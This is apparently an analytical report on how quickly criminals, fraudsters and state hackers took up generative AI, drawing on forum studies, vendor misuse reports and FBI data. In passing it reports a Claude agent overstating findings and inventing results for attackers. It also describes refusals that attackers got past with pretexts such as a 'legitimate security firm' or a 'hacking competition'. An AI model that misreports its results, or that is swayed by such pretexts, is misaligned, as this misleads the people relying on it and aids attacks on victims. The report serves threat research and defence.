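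Contributors were mostly interested in ordinary AI products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI tools, and DeepSeek in 17. Another 50 threads discussed 27 products made for crime, but only six of those came up more than twice. Experienced users dismissed several as scams or as jailbroken versions of ChatGPT (tricked into ignoring its safeguards). About 18% of the conversations centred on worries, such as unreliable code or AI companies reporting users to the police. Contributors found AI more promising for scams than for malware. Exceptions included a man who said in February 2025 that he had used DeepSeek to write several remote-control and cryptocurrency-stealing programs, but nobody could check this.

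*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* covers a longer period on forums that anyone can join. The researchers collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of them read 3,203 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw or to make malware meaningfully better. People who could already program used chatbots to save time, much as they had used search engines before. Beginners gained little from them, and could get ready-made attack scripts anyway. AI had made more difference to spam websites, social-media bots and romance scams.

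The researchers also counted threads by topic, and none of their AI topics reached 100 threads in any month. These counts probably understate interest in AI, because the sorting program assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads in forum sections devoted to AI.

An update to 10 July 2026 found that forum users began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale from January 2026, at the same time as programmers in legitimate companies. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and many complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built. This adoption began about eleven months after Claude Code's first release, which is the forums' closest evidence of the delay before mass use. But that delay is for writing software, and the researchers still saw no major disruption of hacking by the middle of 2026.

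### Why the forums look duller than the headlines

Some headlines are wrong. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, which security professionals quickly debunked. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to present one experiment as a trend. Most of the forum researchers are academics with no product to sell, although one of Dupont's co-authors works for Flare Systems. The researchers also read the dull threads as well as the exciting ones.

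But forums are also a poor place to find the most successful users. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that a gang with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret, and that some contributors are analysts posing as criminals. Neither study had access to private chats, and the *Vibercrime* data also leave out invitation-only forums. The criminals whose exploit Google found were apparently working together in private, so a search of public threads would probably have missed them.

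*Vibercrime* has a good reply to this. A technique that works usually goes on sale on these forums before long, as a guide, a tool or a service, and the paper found no serious malware for sale with a language model built in. This is strong evidence that AI hacking hadn't become routine among ordinary criminals by the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about a method that one group had been using for three months, since others would hardly have had time to copy and sell it.

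Timing also explains some of the difference. Dupont and colleagues' data end on 31 July 2025, the same month Anthropic disrupted the Claude Code extortion campaign. Most of the conversations they read were about chatbots that gave advice or wrote code for a person to run, rather than agents that can break into a network by themselves.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can observe users who never post on a forum. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. They classified 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

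Most users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds, or 560 accounts, used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests also shifted from building malware towards tasks that follow a break-in, such as listing a network's user accounts and automatically copying data out. Guru and colleagues say that users with little or moderate skill were among those moving into live operations.

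Some of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure successful attacks. It is a sum, so a user who clearly intends harm and builds working malware can score highly without having a victim. The 832 accounts are only the banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to classify, which probably favours long, ambitious projects over brief ones. Guru and colleagues also say the number of such attackers is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts can't show that without the number of accounts for each half of the year, which they don't publish. The change in what people asked for is harder to attribute to these problems, though it too could partly reflect what Anthropic had learned to look for.

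About 80% of the accounts, or roughly 665, misused Claude Code within thirteen months of the agent's first release, which is direct evidence about the mass-use lag. Some may not have attacked anyone, and some belonged to state hackers, including the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. Still, hundreds of malicious users had made an agent their normal tool in about a year. *Vibercrime* dates the same change on the forums to January 2026, which fits this timing.

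### The jump in reports after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looks beyond individual cases and tests whether cybercrime as a whole rose when generative AI became available. It uses about 464 million reports from AbuseIPDB, a website where administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or pestered their systems. The reports run from January 2022 to October 2023, about eleven months on each side of ChatGPT's launch.

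Luu and Samuel used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to those after it:

reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after launch + β₃ × time since launch + error

"After launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ is the weekly trend before the launch, β₂ is the jump at the launch, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

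They estimated a jump of 1.12 million reports a week (95% confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), roughly 24% above the 4.6 million or so that the earlier trend would have given. The jump was about the same size in a model that allows for each week's count to resemble the previous week's. They also found a jump of about 720 a week in 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams.

The jump may be real, but the method can't show that AI caused it. An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of the chosen event from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. AbuseIPDB's totals depend on how many administrators send in reports, and an increase in automated reporting would look like an increase in attacks. The collapse of FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the same month as ChatGPT's launch is an obvious rival explanation for the scam data. Luu and Samuel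 controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but that doesn't account for all the ways scammers could exploit thousands of frightened customers. They mention the value of a comparison series that AI shouldn't have affected, but don't report using one. Their robustness checks don't test whether the model finds similar jumps at other dates, which would also have helped.

The shape of the rise doesn't fit AI uptake very well either. If criminals had needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, reports should have risen gradually. In the model, the whole increase comes at the launch, three weeks before the first forum script that Check Point described. The gap between the actual and expected trends then shrank by an estimated 16,670 reports a week. Luu and Samuel call this decrease trivial compared with the initial jump, but over the next 47 weeks it adds up to nearly 800,000, or about 70% of the jump.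 The estimated decrease isn't statistically significant, so the gap may not have shrunk at all. If it did, one would have to explain why criminals took up ChatGPT immediately and then largely lost interest while the models were improving.

Luu and Samuel urge caution about causes. Their study is consistent with AI having had some early effect on cybercrime, but it can't show when criminals first used AI or how long it took to reach mass use.

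### Whether the sceptics and the new cases conflict

The security firm Sophos surveyed criminal forums in 2023 and again about a year later, and both times found more scepticism about AI than use of it. Those surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate Claude Code. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, is harder to set aside because it is based on break-ins that Mandiant investigated during 2025. Mandiant concluded that AI had not directly caused that year's breaches, most of which still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

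This mostly doesn't contradict the cases. Mandiant and the forum researchers studied what typical criminals do, while Anthropic, Google and Sysdig each reported what one criminal or group had done. If one gang in a hundred had started to use agents, reporters would have a steady supply of alarming stories, but an investigator who examined a few hundred break-ins would see only a handful of cases. So the first criminals could adopt a capability within five months even if most took a year or more. The dates also differ, because *M-Trends 2026* covers 2025, whereas the zero-day and JadePuffer reports came out in mid-2026.

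Sources disagree about how much skill a criminal needs to hack with AI. Sysdig's staff told Axios that somebody with no ransomware skills could carry out an operation like JadePuffer's, and Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication only weakly predicted the rest of a user's risk score. But *Vibercrime* found that even in 2026, beginners on the forums complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI without expertise. Selection may explain part of the disagreement, because Anthropic's data leave out people who gave up before doing anything worth banning, and beginners who succeed have less reason to ask a forum for help. JadePuffer partly supports both views, since the agent hacked competently but the operator still ended up with nothing to sell back to the victim.

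Sources also disagree about how useful the AI products sold to criminals are. A government-affairs director at the security firm Halcyon told Axios in July 2026 that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier. A year earlier, Dupont and colleagues had found many such products, but also many customers who thought them worthless. Someone would have to obtain and test the current products to find out whether they have improved, as researchers did with those available in 2023.

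## How soon did fraudsters use generative AI?

Fraudsters in Hong Kong were using AI to apply for loans with other people's faces by July 2023, and possibly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On Dread, a large English-language darknet forum, the first mention of AI that researchers found dates from May 2024 in the bank-fraud community and February 2025 in the money-laundering community. The forum dates alone would suggest that fraudsters were slow to adopt AI, but they may only show when fraudsters started writing about it there.

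### Six stages of fraud

*All the Pieces Matter!*, the study of Dread, covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers started with the forum's main fraud community and listed the 20 communities its members mentioned most often. They dropped general discussion boards, the official channels of criminal marketplaces and communities with fewer than 100 posts. They sorted the remaining nine communities, which had 50,761 accounts, into six stages, from getting hacking tools to laundering the money. Then they searched the text for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots, image generators and face-swapping programs.

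| Stage | What the communities discuss | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund scams | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake IDs, forgeries | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Bank fraud | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
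| Extraction | Money laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |
| Total | | 83 | 1,019 | 0.30% |

The paper reports 1.4 mentions a month before ChatGPT's launch and 29.1 a month afterwards, a 20.3-fold rise. The second figure comes from dividing 1,019 mentions by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Over 38 months, the later rate is 26.8 and the rise is 18.7-fold, so the correction makes little difference. (If the data really end in October 2025, the paper's rate is right and its end date is wrong.) A larger problem is that the paper doesn't adjust for overall activity in the nine communities, whose combined output ranged from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month. If they were busier after the launch, part of the rise reflects that extra activity.

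Still, the hacking community took an interest in AI as soon as ChatGPT came out. That community accounts for 62% of mentions of AI, and AI soon became an ordinary subject there, since posts about it drew no more replies than other posts. In the stolen-card communities, where AI came up much less often, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. The researchers think this was because AI was still a novelty there.

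AI terms reached the bank-fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's launch and the laundering community after 27 months. The researchers offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning defenders could get by watching the hacking and fraud-methods communities. News may travel slowly between the stages because few people take part in both ends of the chain. Only 539 accounts were active in both the hacking and the bank-fraud communities, compared with the roughly 892 the researchers would have expected if users had chosen their communities at random.

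### Eight mentions

The two delays are based on eight mentions, three about bank fraud and five about laundering. If each bank-fraud mention were equally likely to fall in any of the 38 months after ChatGPT's launch, the chance that all three would come after the first 17 months would be (21/38)³. That is about one in six, so the 18-month delay could easily be luck.

The same calculation for the laundering community gives (12/38)⁵, or about 0.3%, which looks much less like luck. But the calculation treats the five mentions as independent, and all five were comments, which tend to cluster. If they came from a single conversation, they count as one event, and the chance of it falling so late rises to 12/38, or almost one in three.

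Both communities are also small. If their members had mentioned AI as often as members of the stolen-card communities did, the bank-fraud community would have produced about six mentions in eight years and the laundering community about eleven. The actual numbers are roughly half that, which suggests somewhat less interest in AI. But a small community can easily go a year or more without mentioning something its members already know about.

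Keyword searches can also pick up false matches and miss real mentions. Gemini is a cryptocurrency exchange as well as Google's chatbot, and GPT is also a way of dividing up a hard disk. The researchers narrowed some ambiguous terms and checked samples of the matches, but they don't report an error rate. One false match among the three or five could shift a first date by months, though a few among 1,019 wouldn't matter. The published list has no entry for plain "AI", so the search might miss a post offering an "AI-made passport".

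Even an accurate search would only show where people discussed AI, and a fraudster who wants to beat a bank's face check may well ask in the fake-ID community, where AI terms appeared before ChatGPT's launch. People also discuss some uses more than others, because a hacker whose AI-written code fails has more reason to post than a scammer who has just used a chatbot to tidy up an email. Most of the AI talk on Dread was about hacking, although *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that AI had made more difference to some kinds of scam than to hacking.

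The Dread researchers acknowledge they can't tell why there was so little discussion of AI for the later stages. AI may be of little use there, the people who do this work may not have adopted it yet, or they may prefer not to discuss it on a forum anyone can read.

### Fake borrowers and a fake meeting

Police and bank records support the last explanation, at least for fraudsters in general. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, described what it called the first detected case involving AI face-swapping. Police suspected a syndicate of stealing people's identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for loans between September 2022 and July 2023.

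Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate* reports that the lenders required a real-time selfie as well as a scanned identity card, so the syndicate used AI-generated images to imitate the people on eight stolen cards. Lenders approved only one of at least 20 applications made this way, for HK$70,000 (about US$9,000). The Standard reported that the syndicate had made up to 90 loan applications altogether and obtained HK$200,000 from four of them, but that the face swap had succeeded only once. The government's later reply gives only the HK$200,000 figure, which makes the AI look more lucrative than it was.

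The syndicate must have started swapping faces by July 2023, ten months before anyone in Dread's bank-fraud community mentioned AI. If it used face swapping from the beginning, it was 20 months ahead of that community and more than two months ahead of ChatGPT's release. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists the case under August 2023, when police made the arrests, so the earliest confirmed attack in that ledger may have begun eleven months before its listed date. The ledger's other four entries for 2023 also predate the community's first mention of AI in May 2024. They are the fake kidnapping; the May 2023 face-swap fraud, carried out over a video call in the Chinese city of Baotou; a WhatsApp video call in the Indian state of Kerala, listed as only suspected; and a voice call to the software company Retool.

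Money launderers also used generative AI before it came up on the forum. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, warned on 13 November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made with generative AI, and used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. The warning came at least three months before the first AI mention in Dread's laundering community. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked the documents a customer had used to open an account, so some of these accounts had probably been open for a while.

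A second Hong Kong syndicate allegedly began in September 2024, five months before that first mention. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reports that its members used AI to blend their own features into the photos on other people's identity cards, then opened bank accounts and took out loans. Police arrested 22 people on suspicion of fraud and of laundering more than HK$190 million.

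None of this shows that Dread's users were secretly using AI, since the Hong Kong syndicates may never have visited an English-language darknet forum. But a bank has to worry about every fraudster who might target it. In early 2024, a bank that relied on the lack of posts about AI bank fraud on Dread would have wrongly concluded that nobody was committing it yet.

By then, the best-known deepfake fraud had already happened. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a group video call with fake colleagues to discuss confidential transactions. The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers, and police received a report on 29 January 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The South China Morning Post reported that police had never before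 seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme.

The police announced the Arup fraud within a week of hearing about it, although the public didn't learn the victim's name until May, when Fortune (2024) and other outlets reported it. The reporting delay was far shorter than for the state hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft exposed the following month. A company that has just lost US$26 million knows that something has gone wrong, but a lender that rejects a suspicious selfie has lost nothing and has less reason to call the police, which may be why the loan syndicate lasted up to eleven months.

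The fake meeting was also simpler than it sounds. According to the Hong Kong government, police believed that the fraudsters had recorded it in advance, using public videos of the executive they were imitating, so the employee couldn't have had a conversation with the people on the screen. The fraudsters gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message. In May 2024, somebody used a similar trick in a video call of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a trading company, and asked for almost HK$4 million.

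### When the tools for faces and voices came out

The Arup fraud came fourteen months after ChatGPT's launch, but that interval means very little because the ChatGPT of November 2022 could neither swap faces nor clone voices, and people had already been able to download face-swapping software for years. The table therefore counts from when a well-known tool of each kind became available. Investigators haven't publicly named the tools used in the first three cases, so those intervals show how long a suitable tool had been available rather than how long these fraudsters took to adopt it.

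| Technique | Starting point | Fraud | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded face swap | DeepFaceLab, a free program: 2018 | Arup: January 2024 | At least five years |
| Face swap for a live check | DeepFaceLive, a free program: 2021 | Hong Kong loans: between September 2022 and July 2023 | Nine months to two and a half years |
| Cloned voice | ElevenLabs' public service: January 2023 | Fake kidnapping: April 2023 (suspected) | Three months |
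| Chatbot text | ChatGPT: November 2022 | Romance scam run from Cambodia: February 2025 | 27 months |

The three-month delay for voice cloning fits other evidence that criminals, or at least officials, reacted quickly. FinCEN's alert cites a warning about AI in family-emergency scams that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, published on 20 March 2023, about two months after ElevenLabs opened its service. But voice-clone fraud probably began earlier. In 2019, the insurer Euler Hermes described a caller who had imitated a German chief executive, apparently with AI, and persuaded a British energy company to send €220,000. The three months therefore measure how quickly people responded after voice cloning became cheap and easy, rather than after it first became possible.

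A face-swapping program from 2018 needed a lot of footage, computing power and patience, and its output might not have fooled a finance department. If the technology became convincing only in 2021 or 2022, fraudsters adopted it much faster than the five years suggest. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* argues that criminals seldom develop frontier technology and mostly repurpose mature products, which does fit the long interval. However, the Arup call is only the first fake video conference that Hong Kong's police knew about, and criminals elsewhere may have staged one earlier.

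The 27 months for chatbot text is probably the least reliable of the four. The Cambodian case is a confirmed entry in *AI Hacking Incidents*, but scammers very probably asked ChatGPT to write messages before 2025. A well-written message doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so investigators usually need the provider's account records or the scammer's computer to confirm chatbot use.

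Some of the evidence from Dread predates ChatGPT. The first AI mention in the hacking community dates from April 2018, before any of the chatbots on the researchers' search list existed, so it was probably about face swapping, unless it was a false match. The fraud-methods communities followed in August 2018 and produced 58 of the 83 early mentions. *All the Pieces Matter!* attributes those to discussion of machine learning and statistics, but the search list has several terms for deepfakes and none for statistics. If many of the 58 were about deepfakes, forum users were discussing them four years before the Hong Kong loan fraud began. Defenders who relied on forum discussion for warning would then have been four years early if they watched one community and ten months late if they watched another.

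### 22,364 complaints to the FBI

All these cases concern first use. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the best-known figures on the scale that AI fraud has since reached. In 2025, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with reported losses of $893 million. That was 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

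| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of that type | AI-related losses | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fraudulent job offers and applications | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

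Business email compromise means impersonating an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, as in the Arup fraud. The shares in the table may be too low, because the FBI gives a crime type for only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and doesn't explain why the other 8,868 have none.

The label covers any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. It therefore includes complaints from people who correctly recognised a cloned voice and from people who wrongly suspected one. It can also include complaints from people who put money into a fake company that claimed to trade cryptocurrency with AI, even if the fraudsters used no AI. This last group could be large, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and 74% of the losses come from complaints that also mention cryptocurrency. The FBI doesn't say how many complainants had fallen for a fraudulent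 AI investment and how many had dealt with a scammer who used AI.

The label must also miss many cases, since victims often don't recognise AI and many never complain to the FBI. The report puts total losses to investment fraud at more than $8 billion, and concludes from the difference between that and the labelled losses that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is very likely true of some victims, but the difference doesn't show it, since much of the $8 billion could have gone to fraudsters who didn't use AI.

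So the true number of AI-assisted frauds could be higher or lower than the 22,364 complaints. Still, the complaints make it likely that such fraud was well beyond a few experiments by 2025. Even if only a tenth of the complainants were right about AI, that would be more than 2,000 cases in one year, mostly in one country. But mass use depends on how many fraudsters use a technology, and the complaints measure the number of victims. The FBI notes that AI lets a scammer quickly generate thousands of different conversations, so a few large operations could account for many of the complaints.

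The figures also don't show when mass use began. The FBI's tables for older victims mark the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024, and the centre's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Thousands of fraudsters could have been using chatbots since 2023 without appearing in any earlier total, or most of them could have started in 2025.

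Hong Kong's figures look very different, partly because its police count something narrower. They received three fraud cases involving deepfakes between January and November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government. Ma reports in *Scam cases up by 11.7% in Hong Kong* that police recorded 44,480 scams in the whole of that year. One deepfake case can involve a syndicate with many victims, and police may not recognise every fake, but three cases are hard to reconcile with routine use of deepfake video in 2024. They are also hard to reconcile with a study, cited by a legislator who questioned the government in June 2024, that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in a year. By then, police had received only three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023.

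The FBI's 2026 figures will allow the first year-to-year comparison. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because people who have read about AI scams are more likely to mention AI when they report a scam.

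## How soon did state hackers use generative AI?

State hackers were using OpenAI's models for research and small coding jobs in 2023. By June 2025, a Russian military group was attacking Ukraine with malware that got its commands from a language model. By mid-September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using an AI agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Each 2025 case came about seven months after the release of the AI it used.

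| What state groups did | AI they relied on | Earliest dated use | Longest possible first-use lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, translation and basic code (Salmon Typhoon, China) | OpenAI's services; ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 | Some time in 2023 | 13 months |
| Malware that queries a model (APT28, Russia) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct: November 2024 | June 2025 | Under 8 months |
| Espionage run mostly by an agent (unnamed group, China) | Claude Code: February 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Under 7 months |
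| Automated analysis of a target's weaknesses (APT31, China) | Gemini, version unknown | Late 2025 | Unknown |
| Break-in with no human at any stage | None | No known state case by November 2026 | None |

The lags are upper limits, because each group may have been using AI for some time before anyone noticed. The lags get shorter, but that doesn't show that states got faster. Salmon Typhoon may have started within two months of ChatGPT's launch, which would make it the quickest of the three.

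### Five groups with chatbot accounts

The public record starts in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI exposed five groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported that the activity came mainly from Iran and North Korea.

Microsoft described how each group used the models. Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for think tanks and experts on the country, and drafted text that was probably for phishing emails to them. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. China's Charcoal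 Typhoon got help with scripts, translation and ordinary hacking tools. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, mostly used the models as a search engine for subjects such as intelligence agencies and regional politics. The model refused the group's request for help with code that looked malicious.

The groups could have done nearly all of this with a search engine, a translation service and a colleague's help. Microsoft hadn't seen them use any particularly new technique, which fits the modest results of OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-4. The Iranian emails probably came closest to doing harm, since a chatbot makes it quicker to write convincingly in a foreign language. The thirteen months are therefore a poor guide to how soon a state would use a model that could break into a network.

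Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) uses Emerald Sleet's questions about a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool to illustrate how attackers research vulnerabilities. The same example had appeared in the February 2024 disclosure, so a researcher who dated it by the later publication would overstate the lag by two years.

### Malware that asks a model for commands

In January 2025, Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, its first long account of how state groups used its Gemini models. These groups had used Gemini much as the five groups had used OpenAI's models, to work faster at things they could already do.

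In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group had found APT28, broadly the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using the malware against Ukraine that June. The program, named PROMPTSTEAL, is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it queries an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for Windows commands that will list the computer's details and copy documents. It reaches the model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys. It then runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

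Alibaba had released the model in November 2024, so APT28 adopted it within eight months. But the ransomware program MalTerminal suggests that somebody had already made GPT-4 do a harder version of this job by November 2023. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the capability lag is about 27 months. APT28 may have seen little reason to hurry, because a competent programmer could have written the commands into the malware directly. Generating them with a model probably made the malware somewhat harder for security software to recognise, which is useful but would not change an espionage operation much.

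Other state groups in Google's November report were still using a chatbot as an assistant, though for harder work than in 2024. The Iranian group MuddyWater, which had previously relied on public hacking tools, used Gemini for research while developing its own malware. A suspected Chinese group got help with cloud systems it didn't know well. Another Chinese group asked Gemini to help find weaknesses in a system the group had broken into. Gemini refused, but gave useful answers after the group said it was taking part in a hacking competition.

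### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

On 13 November 2025, eight days after Google's report, Anthropic disclosed a much more automated operation. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days investigating and closing accounts. According to the legal and security website Lawfare, Anthropic believed the group behind the operation was Chinese and state-sponsored, with goals that matched those of China's Ministry of State Security. The group had tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

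The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. A person chose the target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks and gave them to Claude. The attackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack.

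Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had provided too little evidence. It hadn't named the victims or published the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, so other investigators couldn't look for the same group on their own networks. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools and had failed against most of their targets. Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse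 of AI* (September 2026) does include technical traces for several newer cases.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as work. An agent that sends thousands of requests does nearly all the work by volume, even if a person makes every important decision. But Anthropic could read the prompts, so it had good evidence that the group was using Claude Code by mid-September, whatever share of the work the agent did.

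Claude Code came out as a preview on 24 February 2025 and in general release on 22 May. If we take 15 September as the date of detection, the campaign began less than 203 days after the preview and less than 116 days after the general release, because the group must have built its framework and started work before Anthropic caught it. Publication took another two months, compared with perhaps a year or more in Salmon Typhoon's case.

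### Agents and the search for new flaws

Google was slower than Anthropic to see state groups use agents. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic's disclosure, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in agents, but it hadn't yet seen them used in real attacks. It also hadn't seen AI give any state group a breakthrough. Google and Anthropic may both have been right about their own customers, but a researcher who relied only on Google's reports would have missed the September 2025 campaign and dated state use of agents to 2026.

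Google had noticed some early signs in late 2025. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher and got Gemini to analyse weaknesses and write test plans aimed at particular American organisations. In one case it said it was trying out Hexstrike, an open tool that connects models to hacking software. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI tool for finding flaws in code. Google could also connect some prompts to later attacks, which had been hard in 2024. One group that it hasn't linked to any country used Gemini to look for certain email addresses and soon sent phishing messages to all of them.

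By May 2026, state groups were researching vulnerabilities on a larger scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published exploits worked. Attackers had also experimented with a plug-in for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from a Chinese website. A suspected Chinese group had used Hexstrike and Strix, another open tool, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google didn't give the dates or model versions needed to calculate a lag for any of these cases. The report's only AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw came from criminals.

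Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the most detailed case of a state group automating its routine work. Anthropic disrupted a Russian operation that it says fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular focus on drone makers. Its AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if one did, rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

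People still chose the targets and otherwise mainly adjusted the "skills", the reusable instructions that told Claude Code what to do. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and had disrupted its cases by August 2026, so the group adopted skills within ten months.

In a second espionage case in the report, a team of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, had Claude search network equipment for vulnerabilities around the clock. One automated workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The team had also confirmed, in its own lab, several unknown flaws in a major security product. But Anthropic doesn't name a state sponsor, and two of the operators were undergraduates, so this may not be state use.

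The same caution applies to a widely reported case from November 2026. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system Google calls exploit_agent, which studies security updates to work out which flaws they fix, then writes and uses exploits without human direction. Google's analysts inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but didn't name a group or a state. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which would be at least as likely to interest criminals as spies. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

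The clearest evidence that a state might soon reach the same point comes from China. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, which Otto says was probably meant for espionage. This may be the same project that SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) had described two months earlier, in which a Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate both the break-in and the work that follows it.

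### What each country uses AI for

TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* examines why hackers aligned with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran adopt AI as they do, and explains it partly by each country's circumstances. The cases that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have published fit this approach quite well.

| Country | Main uses in the published cases | An advanced use, and when |
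|---|---|---|
| China | Coding, vulnerability research, profiling targets | Agent-run espionage, September 2025 |
| Russia | Malware and phishing against Ukraine and its supporters | Automatic rebuilding of malware, by August 2026 |
| North Korea | Cryptocurrency theft, fake recruiters | Mass testing of known exploits, by May 2026 |
| Iran | Phishing, false identities, translation | Research for custom malware, by November 2025 |

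North Korea's hackers have to earn money for the government, and one group, UNC1069, uses AI to support cryptocurrency theft. Another, UNC2970, looked up technical job roles and salaries at defence companies to pose as a recruiter. Iran's groups have long relied on deceiving individuals. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the target to reply. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* reports that attackers traced to Iran later used Gemini to work out the camera angles and lighting for realistic fake images. Nearly all of Russia's best-documented cases relate to the war in Ukraine.

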